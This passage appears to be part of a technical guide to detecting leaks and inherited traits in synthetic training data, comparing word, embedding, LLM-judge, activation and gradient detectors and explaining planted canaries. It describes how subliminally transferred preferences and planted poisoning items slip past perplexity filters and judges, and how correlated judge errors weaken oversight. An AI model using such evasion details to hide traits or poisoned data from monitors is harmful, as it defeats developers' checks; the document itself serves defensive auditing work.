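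Questioning the generator works best for traits that the auditor thinks to ask about. A conditional trait is much harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained generators to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. An auditor who used only men's names would have seen nothing unusual. Students trained on the generators' probabilities for number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. Students trained only on the text of the sequences also learned the rule, but this took 4.5 million sequences and the rate peaked at 17%.

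Sometimes the auditor has only the data, because another company generated it or the generator is no longer available. Inspecting samples is an unreliable substitute for examining the generator. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a test across model families in which no word-frequency filter or LLM judge flagged more than 6% of the affected samples. However, Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and LLM judges could often identify the preference by reading the data.

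A search over the whole dataset can do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method that looks for the system prompt that best explains the data. For each candidate prompt *s*, it calculates

*L*(*s*) = average of −log *p*(response | question, *s*),

where *p* is the probability that the original model assigns to the response. With enough unfiltered data, the prompt that generated the responses has the lowest possible *L*. Nobody can try every prompt, so SALVE first optimizes a set of vectors in place of a written prompt. It then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that lower *L* most.

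The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets of numbers, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the generator's favourite animal. Seven other search methods never recovered the animal, including one that gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and asked it to propose prompts. SALVE also recovered preferences from the Llama datasets that had barely affected the student models trained on them. On randomly chosen preference pairs, it almost always produced generic prompts, which suggests that it doesn't routinely invent traits.

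Researchers have tested SALVE only on datasets they built to contain a hidden trait, usually from a single prompt, so it is not yet a routine screening tool. A real dataset may come from many prompts, and SALVE may find only the most obvious trait. It can also invent details. One prompt it recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to compliment the user, followed by judgmental remarks about carbohydrates. A developer should treat a recovered prompt as a lead and check it by questioning the generator, if it is available, or by training one student model on the suspect data and another on a control dataset.

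## Choosing between word, statistical and model-based detectors

The choice of detector depends largely on what the developer has. Word matching requires the protected text, or at least a list of terms from it. Comparing word counts requires a clean reference dataset. Methods that use a model's activations or gradients require an open model and usually a suspicion about what is wrong. A developer who has only a dataset bought from another company and some test questions to protect can still use word matching, an embedding search and an LLM judge.

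| Detector | Input | Needs | Cost | Can find | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The words of each item | Protected text or a list of terms | Very low | Copies, names, codes | Misses rewording and translation |
| Word-frequency comparison | Word counts for the whole dataset | A clean reference set | Very low | Words used slightly too often | Flags differences in topic |
| Likelihood score | The probability a model gives each item | A model that reveals probabilities | One model run per item | Garbled or odd text | Passes fluent leaks |
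| Embedding similarity | One vector per item | Protected text and an embedding model | One small-model run per item | Rewording, and sometimes translation | Confuses the same topic with the same content |
| Classifier trained on suspect and clean data | Wording and format | Examples of both | Low once trained | Weak patterns across many items | Picks up harmless differences |
| LLM judge | The meaning of an item or pair | A definition of a leak, and usually the protected text | High | Rewording and some implied facts | Misses what it must infer, and patterns across items |
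| Activation projection | A model's internal state on each item | An open model and a known trait | One model run per item | Traits chosen in advance | Misses every other trait |
| Gradient attribution | The change each item would make to a model | A trained model and examples of the unwanted behaviour | Very high | Items that taught a known trait | Works for some models and traits only |

Word matching takes less compute when the test questions are indexed. *K2-Horizon* stores the n-grams of its test questions in an index and looks up those of each training document there, so it doesn't have to compare every document with every question. Yang and colleagues estimate the compute as proportional to the size of the training set times the size of the test set, as if a developer had to make all those comparisons.

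### Word counts and trained classifiers

A word-frequency comparison measures how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a clean one. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 10,000 words of a very large reference set. A suspect dataset of a million words should contain it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10, so 150 uses would be suspicious. But a dataset may contain 20,000 different words, and about 54 of them would differ by three or more standard deviations by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the developer has to raise the threshold to about 4.7 standard deviations. Real text needs an even higher threshold, because a word that occurs once in a document tends to occur there again.

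Yousefiramandi and Cooney audited their synthetic patents by comparing how often label names appeared in real and synthetic text. This worked well because both sets covered the same technology. A reference set on another subject would have produced hundreds of differences unrelated to leakage.

A single number for the distance between the two datasets is hard to interpret, so it isn't a good replacement for all these counts. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured how far each synthetic dataset lay from the real patents in embedding space. With 165 real patents to train on, the more distant synthetic datasets improved their classifier more (a correlation of 0.95), but with 1,409 they improved it less (−0.73). Since distance isn't a consistent guide to whether a dataset is useful, a developer shouldn't treat it as a measure of leakage either.

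A small classifier can combine thousands of differences that are each too slight to notice in a word count. The developer trains it to tell suspect texts from clean ones, then tests it on texts left out of training. Suppose the test set has 10,000 texts, half of them clean, and the classifier labels 52% correctly. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so 52% is four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and the two datasets almost certainly differ.

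But this classifier would be useless as a filter. If its errors are balanced, deleting everything it flags would remove 52% of the suspect texts and 48% of the clean ones. The difference it found may also be harmless, such as a newer version of the generator or a longer prompt. The best reference set therefore comes from the same generator with the same prompts, without the protected information. When Draganov and colleagues tested detectors on data with an inherited trait, a classifier trained on labelled examples was right only about 30% of the time across five classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Neither filtering with that classifier nor filtering out embedding outliers reliably removed the trait.

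### Likelihood scores

A likelihood score measures how well a language model predicts a text. The usual version is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. If the model always hesitates between four equally likely tokens, the perplexity is 4. Developers discard the texts with the highest perplexity, which gets rid of scanning errors and gibberish.

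Leaks in generated text rarely look like gibberish, because the generator picks tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to flag 5% of clean items caught between 0% and 2.8% of items planted to corrupt a model, fewer than deleting 5% of items at random would catch. Discarding the items with the lowest perplexity instead would also remove a lot of plain, well-written text. Perplexity is useful for cleaning up a dataset but should not count as a leak check.

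### The trouble with a similarity threshold

Embedding similarity is the obvious next step after word matching, since two texts with the same meaning should have similar vectors. The developer picks a similarity threshold and removes every training item that exceeds it when compared with any test question. But texts on the same subject also have similar vectors, and how similar they are depends on the subject.

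Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between different questions in the same MMLU subject. A threshold of 0.8 would separate rewordings from other questions in abstract algebra but miss rewordings in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

Embedding similarity produces the most false matches in narrow fields. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public training datasets for questions from CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity test. Embedding similarity matched 28% of the questions to something in Tülu 3 and 33% to something in Alpaca, both general datasets. An LLM judge confirmed only 0.6% and 2.2%. The researchers suggest that the embedding model had seen little security text, so it could not make fine distinctions and treated shared jargon as shared content.

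### Retrieve, then judge

Yang and colleagues proposed using similarity only to make a shortlist, and leaving the decision to a language model. The method has four steps:

1. Turn every training item and every protected item into a vector. Split long documents first, because one vector for a whole chapter says little about a single paragraph.
2. For each protected item, take the *k* training items with the highest cosine similarity.
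3. Show an LLM judge each pair and ask whether the training item is a leak, under a written definition.
4. Remove the training items that the judge identifies as leaks, and have a person check the uncertain ones.

For the duck-egg question, the shortlist might include the rewording and several other problems about selling farm produce. All of these would score highly on similarity, and the judge has to pick out the one with the same meaning as the original.

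With a million training items and 1,000 test questions, judging every pair would take a billion calls to the judge. Setting *k* = 100 reduces that to 100,000, and the number stays the same if the training set grows.

Yang and colleagues tested the main detectors on pairs of questions. Half the pairs were a question and its rewording, and the rest were random. The table gives the range of each detector's F1 scores across three MMLU subjects. Random guessing would score 0.5.

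| Detector | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mainly English embedding model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 | Not run | Not run |
| Embeddings from a code model | Not run | Not run | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

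The judge is the only detector that did well in every column. Its lowest score was 0.94, on sociology. Because Yang and colleagues report no false positives for it on MMLU, that score means it missed about 11 of 100 rewordings.

The comparison overstates the performance of every detector except the 10-gram match, because the rewordings were selected to evade that kind of filter. Half the pairs were leaks, whereas almost none are in a real dataset. The clean pairs were also random, which made them much easier to reject than the near neighbours on a shortlist.

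Xin (2026) ran a harder and more recent test in *What Should We Remove?*, using 16 public datasets of mathematics problems with about 1.67 million items. Word matching and embedding search produced a list of candidate pairs, and two reviewers labelled 594 of them without knowing what any detector had decided. The table shows results for 146 pairs from datasets and test questions that Xin had set aside, weighted to represent the full list. Each similarity rule also removes whatever the word-overlap rule removes.

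| Removal rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed from all 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| LLM judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

No similarity threshold had both high precision and high recall. The thresholds also behaved very differently on the other 448 pairs, where a threshold of 0.95 had a precision of only 21%. A developer who tuned a threshold on one dataset would therefore have little idea how well it would work on the next. The judge's precision on those 448 pairs was 95%, or 81% if every pair the reviewers found uncertain counts as a mistake.

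Xin also took 80 items from the candidate list and had reviewers check every match for each. The 0.80 threshold would have removed 59 of them, 52 wrongly. The judge removed six, five correctly and one unclear. A judge that was wrong in 45% of its removals would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time, so the larger sample of pairs is better evidence for the judge.

These recall figures cover only leaks that word matching or embedding search had already put on the candidate list. They also depend on what counts as a leak. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with the same template but different numbers as clean, so they would not count the question about Diane's age as a leak of the one about Emil's. Spiesberger and colleagues would count it, so many of the 52 "wrong" removals might be right under their definition.

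Even the loosest threshold removed less than 1% of the data. A developer who has plenty of data and only wants to remove leaks may reasonably accept thousands of false positives and skip the judge. Skipping it doesn't work for measuring how much of a dataset is contaminated, because the estimate would be several times too high.

### When leaks are rare

The reason for a shortlist is not only cost. Suppose a developer compares one test question with 10,000 training items, four of which are semantic duplicates of it. That is the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP. Their judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, it would flag

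0.055 × 9,996 ≈ 550

clean items and at most four real duplicates. Fewer than 1% of the flagged items would be leaks, so a reviewer would have to read about 140 of them to find each one.

A judge with better recall would not help, because there are only four leaks to find. For at least half of the flagged items to be leaks, the judge could wrongly flag no more than four items, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. The false-positive rate therefore has to be about as low as the leak rate.

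The estimate of 550 false alarms is probably too high for a varied dataset, because Spiesberger and colleagues measured the 5.5% rate on pairs that an embedding search had already selected as similar. A judge should make fewer mistakes on clearly unrelated text, such as a soup recipe. But even a rate of 0.5% would produce 50 false alarms for four leaks.

Retrieval changes the result by removing most clean items before the judge can misclassify them. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of items were duplicates. At that rate, all four duplicates would be among the nearest ten items. The table assumes the judge recognizes every duplicate it is shown.

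| What the judge checks | Duplicates among them | Expected false alarms | Share of flagged items that are leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 items | 4 | 550 | 0.7% |
| The nearest 100 | 4 | 5.3 | 43% |
| The nearest 10 | 4 | 0.33 | 92% |
| The nearest 10, if two duplicates rank lower | 2 | 0.44 | 82% |

In the last row, the search has missed half of the leaks, but most of the items it flagged are real leaks, so a reviewer who checks them might conclude that the method works well. Precision doesn't measure what retrieval left out. Neither does the estimate of four in 10,000, because Spiesberger and colleagues calculated it from the nearest 0.1% and counted no duplicates beyond that.

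Using a small *k* is the simplest way to miss leaks. Yang and colleagues used *k* = 1 to search CodeAlpaca, which is enough to tell whether a test question has a close rewording in the data but can find only one copy. In the CodeForces search, *k* = 1 would have missed most of the problems for which Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate. Dozens of near-identical copies of a popular exercise may also fill the whole shortlist, so it helps to remove near-duplicates within the training data before searching.

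Retrieval also misses any leak that does not resemble the protected text. The mortgage sentence is about household budgets, so its vector may be far from that of a report on the central bank. A single leaked sentence can have little effect on the averaged vector of a long document. If the protected information is a preference for owls and the leak is in a list of numbers, no search text would find it.

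### Where judges fail

An LLM judge is good at recognizing that two texts say the same thing, but less good at working out what follows from one of them. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used did worst on test problems that were special cases of the training item. To see the leak in the mortgage sentence, a judge has to do the arithmetic and notice that the date is too early. If the prompt only asks whether the text mentions an interest-rate cut, the judge can correctly answer "no". It is more likely to catch the leak if the prompt asks what a reader could infer from the text and a second step compares the answer with the protected facts.

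Judges also work on one item or pair at a time, so they can't find a pattern that exists only across the dataset. Showing a judge 15 of Sonnet's stories together might reveal the missing lighthouse, but establishing that a generator picks "large" over "big" 52% of the time requires a script to count thousands of choices.

A developer might hope to catch a judge's mistakes with a second judge. This works only as far as the two make different mistakes. If each has a false-positive rate *f* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the share of clean items that both flag is

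*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

If each judge wrongly flags 5.5% of clean items (*f* = 5.5%) and their errors are independent, both would flag about 30 of the 9,996 clean items. With a correlation of 0.25, both would flag about 160. The same formula applies to missed leaks. If each judge misses 10%, both would miss 1% if their errors were independent and about 3.3% with a correlation of 0.25.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. The task was judging whether claims were true, so the correlation for leak detection could be quite different. The paper notes that it may well be higher when one model judges another's writing.

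Better models don't solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also that mistakes are even more similar between models that share a developer or an architecture. A strong judge is still useful because it makes fewer mistakes, but adding a second one helps less than you would expect from its accuracy alone.

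Using a cheap judge first and sending only its uncertain cases to an expensive one can also bring little improvement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on grading tasks and found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a cheaper kind of model. Combining the two helped little because the LLM judge either never received the cases behind those mistakes or got them wrong too.

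The same problem arises between the judge and the generator. A modern generator writes the ether exercise because its training text makes that the natural question to ask about the experiment. A judge trained on much the same text may not flag it for the same reason. *Preference Leakage* (2025) lists three ways the two can be related: they can be the same model, one can be built from the other or trained on its output, or both can come from one family. Developers should check for all three, including the less obvious case of a judge that a different company trained on the generator's answers.

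### Activations and gradients

If a leak doesn't show in the text, it may still show in what the text does to a model. The cheaper approach uses activations. The developer finds a direction *v* in the model's internal state that corresponds to a trait, runs each text through the model, and calculates how far the activations *h* point that way:

score = *h* · *v* / |*v*|.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried this on two sets of training texts that taught the same seven false facts in different ways. One set made models misaligned. Of the eight traits measured, only sycophancy distinguished the two sets for every fact. The experiment did not establish whether the same signal would appear in texts written another way. The method's main weakness, according to the paper, is that it measures only traits someone chose beforehand. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset usually doesn't know which trait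 to choose.

Reading models' activations does not make their errors more independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared models' written verdicts with those of probes trained on their activations. The probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated between models as those in the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

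Gradient attribution asks more directly which items taught a model something. The gradient of a training item shows how one step of training on it would change each of the model's weights. If the same change would also make the answer "dog" more likely, the item probably contributes to a preference for dogs. The standard measure is the influence function,

IF(*z*) = ∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*),

where *L* is the training loss, *z* is the training item, *q* is a question with the answer "dog", and *H*⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the loss is to each change in the weights. For a language model, *H* is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

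*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on number sequences from generators with a preference for a particular animal, using three student models and three animals for each. The best approximation, EK-FAC, worked very well for a Qwen model and a preference for dogs. Training on the 30% of sequences with the highest scores passed on the preference as strongly as training on the whole dataset, and so did training on the top 10% of individual tokens. No keyword filter or judge could have found those sequences, because they contain only numbers.

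The same method worked much less well for elephants on the same model. Scoring whole sequences gave a ranking that was close to useless for an Olmo model, except with dogs. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable and had some effect in every case, probably because a few tokens carry the signal and averaging over a sequence hides it. The researchers found no consistent explanation for why the method works in some cases and fails in others.

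Weckbecker and colleagues also had two advantages that most developers lack. They knew which animal to ask about, and they calculated the gradients on a model that already had the preference. The method can therefore help clean a dataset after someone has discovered a trait, but it is a poor way to look for one. *AI Integrity* (June 2026), a report on hidden loyalties in AI systems, reported no known technique for detecting subliminal learning attacks. That is slightly too pessimistic given the results with dogs, and with SALVE on datasets built for the purpose, but it fairly describes what a developer can rely on.

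### Which detector to run first

The word filter should come first because it takes little compute and finds copies that embedding search can miss. Weerawardhena and colleagues checked a dataset built from CTIBench, another security test. For the multiple-choice part of the test, exact matching found 33.4% of the questions in the dataset, while embedding similarity found only 13.5%. This is probably because the dataset surrounds each question with other text, which changes the vector but leaves the question's words intact. Removing these copies first also keeps them from filling the shortlists later.

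If the protected information exists as text, such as test questions, private records or a list of later events, the developer should next use retrieval and a judge. The judge should come from a different model family than the generator, and the developer should decide before running it whether a problem whose numbers have been changed counts as a leak. Reading a sample of the pairs the judge rejected is as important as reading the ones it accepted.

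Tests on the whole dataset belong after filtering, on the exact version that the student will train on. They include word-frequency comparisons, a classifier trained to tell the dataset from a clean control set, and a watermark test if the developer has the key. Any copied test questions still in the data would distort the word counts and give the classifier an easy way to tell the datasets apart, which could hide a weaker pattern. Filtering can also create a pattern, for instance by removing most of the texts on one subject.

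If one of these tests finds a difference that the developer can't explain, deleting items is unlikely to fix it, because the signal may be spread thinly over all of them. Regenerating the data without the protected information in the prompt, or with a different generator, is usually better. Activation and gradient methods are worth the effort only when the developer suspects a particular trait and cannot replace the data.

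## Measuring a filter with planted canaries

The word "canary" has two meanings in this field. A canary string is a unique label that authors put in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of their training data. The string works only if developers choose to filter for it. A planted canary is a known record that a tester inserts into data to measure how much gets through a filter.

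### Canary strings

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, includes the same long random identifier in each task. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that this helps detect models that trained on the tests. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one, so that a filter for the original would catch them too. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the practice has not spread far, and that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no identifier.

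A label protects only copies of the text that include it. Suppose a developer gives a generator a labelled page containing the duck-egg question and asks for similar exercises. The generator will almost never copy the label, a string of random digits, into a story about ducks. Its output restates the question without the label, so an exact search for the label finds nothing. The developer should therefore search the generator's inputs, where the label is still attached. That won't help if the generator already learned the question in its own training.

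Labels also get lost when someone quotes a question on a forum, or when a script splits a long page and separates the label from the question. Some leaked material never had a label. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports. A label on the test can't keep those reports out of a training set.

### When a model recites the string

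*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string. The string is too long to guess, so unless a model could search the web, its training data must have contained it.

A model could learn a benchmark's canary string without training on the test questions, because the string also appears in ordinary blog posts about AI, as *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes. The string therefore doesn't support the inference in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data. Recall of the test itself is much better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes an experiment in which GPT-4-base reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks.

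If a model fails to produce the canary string, that is weak evidence that it did not train on the documents the string labels. The developer may have removed every labelled document but kept unlabelled copies, or the model may have trained on the string without memorizing it.

Dave Orr has confirmed that Google searches for the contents of benchmarks instead of filtering for the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers this weaker and gives the example of ornithologists discussing a test question about hummingbirds. A reply to the post argues that a content search should catch that discussion with or without a label. The reply is right about the example, since ornithologists are unlikely to add a canary string to their conversation. But if the search matches wording, it will miss anyone who discusses the question without quoting it. Developers may as well do both, because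 searching for a fixed string takes almost no compute.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses one canary string to detect two kinds of leak. The string appears in the public repository and in every item of a private test set. If a model reproduces it and the developers never had access to the repository, the paper treats this as a sign that the private set leaked. But the model could also have learned the string from a copy of the public files. Using a different string for the private set would distinguish the two cases.

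### What Meeus and colleagues planted

Meeus and colleagues used planted records to measure how much private text leaks into synthetic text. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Take a private dataset and prepare 1,000 canaries. Insert about half of them, chosen at random, 12 times each.
2. Fine-tune a generator, Mistral-7B, on the result.
3. Have the generator write a synthetic dataset as large as the private one, using plain prompts such as a request for a sentence with a positive sentiment.
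4. Give an attacker the synthetic text and all 1,000 canaries, and ask which ones went in.

The attacker cannot question the generator or read its probabilities. The best attack counts pairs of adjacent words in the synthetic text and estimates the probability of each word *w*ⱼ in a canary from the word before it:

*P*(*w*ⱼ | *w*ⱼ₋₁) = (*C*(*w*ⱼ₋₁ *w*ⱼ) + 1)/(*C*(*w*ⱼ₋₁) + *V*),

where *C* is a count and *V* is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities gives the canary's score. A canary made of common phrases would score highly even if nobody had inserted it, so the attacker divides the score by the average from four reference datasets. To make these, the attacker trains four more generators, each with a different half of the canaries. This requires the rest of the private data, which few real attackers would have, but a developer checking their own pipeline does.

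The table gives each attack's AUC, the chance that the attack ranks an inserted canary above one that was left out.

| Canaries | Word pairs | Embedding similarity | Attack with access to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Real news articles | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Real sentences from SNLI, a test of logical inference | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Generated text with its own label, added to SNLI | 0.77 | 0.57 | Over 0.99 |

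Another version of the paper gives slightly lower figures of 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.66 for the news. The 0.77 is a special case because those canaries belonged to an invented category called "canary", and the generator received prompts for that category. Similar canaries with ordinary category labels scored 0.53.

An attack with an AUC of 0.74 can still miss most records. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the canaries left out, the word-pair attack found about 10% of the inserted film reviews and 5% of the inserted news articles.

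A word filter could barely have detected the leak. In a further experiment with 50-word canaries, an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the synthetic text when the canary had been planted, and 4.1 when it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The most exposed canary's longest match with any synthetic text was 52 of its 296 characters, mostly "Embed from Getty Images" written twice. A 13-gram rule would not have caught this match, and neither would the 50-character GPT-4 rule, which ignores spaces and punctuation and so would count only 42 characters.

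### Why random strings make poor canaries

Canaries that are close to random are hard to detect from synthetic text alone, even though generators memorize random strings well and such strings can't turn up by chance. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries were easier to detect when they attacked the generator directly. When they had only the synthetic text, the AUC rose at first as the canaries became stranger, then fell towards 0.5 as they became close to random.

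This happens because a generator writes one word at a time, so it reaches a memorized passage only if the words so far lead there. When prompted for a film review, it starts with text that sounds like one. It almost never starts with a canary's random characters, so it almost never produces the rest of the string.

Because random strings clearly fail as canaries, Meeus and colleagues built canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely. The benefit was modest and uneven. Canaries that opened with 30 words from a real film review had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for fully generated canaries and 0.74 for real reviews. For news, a 20-word opening worked best, at 0.72, but a 10-word opening scored 0.65, which was worse than using no real opening (0.69).

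A developer who plants fake passwords in the private data and finds none in the output has learned very little about whether ordinary records leaked. Zhao and colleagues list searches for planted secrets among the audits that routinely produce false negatives.

### A stronger test can reverse the verdict

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced the word-pair counts with a second language model. They planted 3,000 canaries in a collection of company emails, held out 3,000 similar ones as controls, and used a fine-tuned generator to write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained the second model on the synthetic emails and checked which canaries it assigned a higher probability after training. The table shows the share of planted canaries that each test detected at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would detect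 1%.

| Canary | Copies planted | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opening, unusual ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Generated email with very unusual wording | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Real opening, unusual ending | 3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The word-pair test did worse here than in the original experiment, partly because Mitchell and colleagues ran it without reference datasets. Still, a developer who used either this test or the stronger test with random tokens would have concluded that almost nothing leaked. The number of copies matters just as much, because many pipelines remove duplicates before training, which would turn ten copies into one and make the canary much harder to detect.

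Anyone who repeats this test should train the second model on the synthetic text alone. The paper's prose describes this setup, but its pseudocode also adds the planted canaries to the training data. The second model would then learn the canaries directly, so the test couldn't show whether the synthetic text leaked them.

### Matches that happen by chance

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage without planted records. They split the source records at random, generated synthetic text from one half, and used the other half as a control. For one financial dataset, the synthetic text contained 763 personal details that each belonged to a single record. Of these, 492 came from the half the generator had trained on and 271 from the control half. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 would probably have appeared anyway. That leaves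 about 221 as evidence of a leak, less than half of what a developer would have counted without the control.

They also told Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite records, leaving out personal details and not copying sentences. In a dataset called Postings, only 121 of about 33,000 unique details appeared in the output, though 116 of those came from the rewritten half. The meaning survived much better. For reader comments from the *New York Times*, embedding similarity distinguished rewritten comments from controls with an AUC of 0.93, while the test from Meeus and colleagues scored 0.51 on its planted canaries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 0.93 covers only the most distinctive comments.

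This reverses the earlier result, in which word pairs beat embeddings, probably because each synthetic comment here was a rewrite of one real comment, so its closest match was easy to find. The generator in the earlier experiment wrote new text, and its leaks were spread over the whole dataset. A developer should therefore choose the test based on how the data was made.

### Measuring recall for each form of leak

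All of these experiments plant or hold out records *before* generation, so they measure what gets through the generator. To measure a filter, a developer plants finished leaks in the generated dataset:

1. Draw protected facts or test questions at random from the full list, and use a different one for each plant.
2. Turn them into training items in four forms: verbatim, reworded, translated, and implied by a claim too precise for its source. Have a person confirm that each item really leaks.
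3. Write a similar number of clean items with the same model and prompts, to serve as controls.
4. Have someone who does not run the filter insert all of these at random places in a copy of the dataset, and store their identifiers in a separate file.
5. Fix the filter's settings, run it, and only then open the file.
6. Report recall separately for each form, along with the share of controls that the filter flagged.

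The controls show whether the filter detects the leaks or just the style of the model that wrote them. Discarding plants because a filter catches or misses them skews the measured recall. For example, Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that had passed an overlap check, so their 10-gram filter appeared to have a recall of zero. If the developer changes the filter after seeing which plants it missed, the next measurement needs new plants.

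Here are invented results for a filter with 300 plants in each form:

| Form | Caught | Recall | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 300 | 100% | At least 99% |
| Reworded | 240 | 80% | 75–84% |
| Translated | 195 | 65% | 59–70% |
| Precise claim | 45 | 15% | 11–19% |

The filter caught 780 of the 1,200 plants, an overall recall of 65%, but that number depends on the mix of plants. With 900 verbatim plants and 100 of each other form, the same filter would score 88%. Verbatim leaks are the easiest to write, so a test can easily include too many of them and inflate the overall recall, even by accident.

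### How many plants are enough

The filter caught all 300 verbatim plants, but this doesn't prove that it never misses one. If it misses a share *m* of such leaks, the chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a filter catches all 300 planted canaries, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* plants without a miss, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 plants. A developer who spreads 300 plants evenly over five forms has 60 of each, which can only show that the miss rate for each form is below about 5%.

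The calculation assumes that the plants are independent. Three hundred plants made by rewording ten facts 30 times each are not, because a filter that recognizes one version of a fact will probably recognize others. If the results for versions of the same fact have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 plants are worth about

300/(1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent ones, and a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of nearly 7%.

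Recall also lets us estimate how many leaks remain in the data. Suppose the filter with 80% recall on reworded leaks finds 40 real reworded leaks. The dataset probably had about 40/0.8 = 50, so about 10 remain. This estimate works only if real leaks are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

Planted records can also make a negative result more informative. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tested models for memorized benchmarks and mostly found none. Because the researchers had tried their method on test sets they planted themselves, they could also conclude that the models had probably not seen most of these benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times.

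### Leaks that nobody planted

Recall on planted leaks is usually higher than recall on real ones, because people plant the forms they can think of. Often the same people designed the filter, so it already handles those forms.

The CodeForces duplicates show how large the error can be. Only about 27% of them were near-copies, rewordings or translations, while most were different problems with the same algorithm. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the first group and 10% of everything else. A developer who plants only copies, rewordings and translations will measure a recall of 95%, but the filter's recall on all the duplicates will be

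0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.10 ≈ 33%.

More plants would only make the 95% more exact.

Reading a random sample of what the filter passed can reveal new forms of leakage, but the sample has to be large. In the invented dataset with 70 leaks left among 9,871 items, a reviewer who read 300 items would expect to find about two leaks and would have a 12% chance of finding none. It also helps if someone who did not build the filter writes some of the canaries, with no instructions about form.

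*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a canary that doesn't depend on the form of the leak. For AI agents that improve themselves against a set of test cases, the paper adds cases whose reference answers no honest analysis could produce, so a perfect score triggers an audit. A developer of training data could similarly put an odd wrong answer in the answer key for a few problems. If the generated solutions arrive at those answers, the generator has probably used the key, however the information reached it. The absence of the planted answers proves less, because a generator that has the key may still solve the problems correctly on its own.

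A trait or an encoded cue can't be planted in one record, so the developer has to add a known pattern to a whole batch and check whether the dataset-level tests find it. For example, the developer could use "employment" in one group of loan summaries and "job" in the other.

### Getting the plants out again

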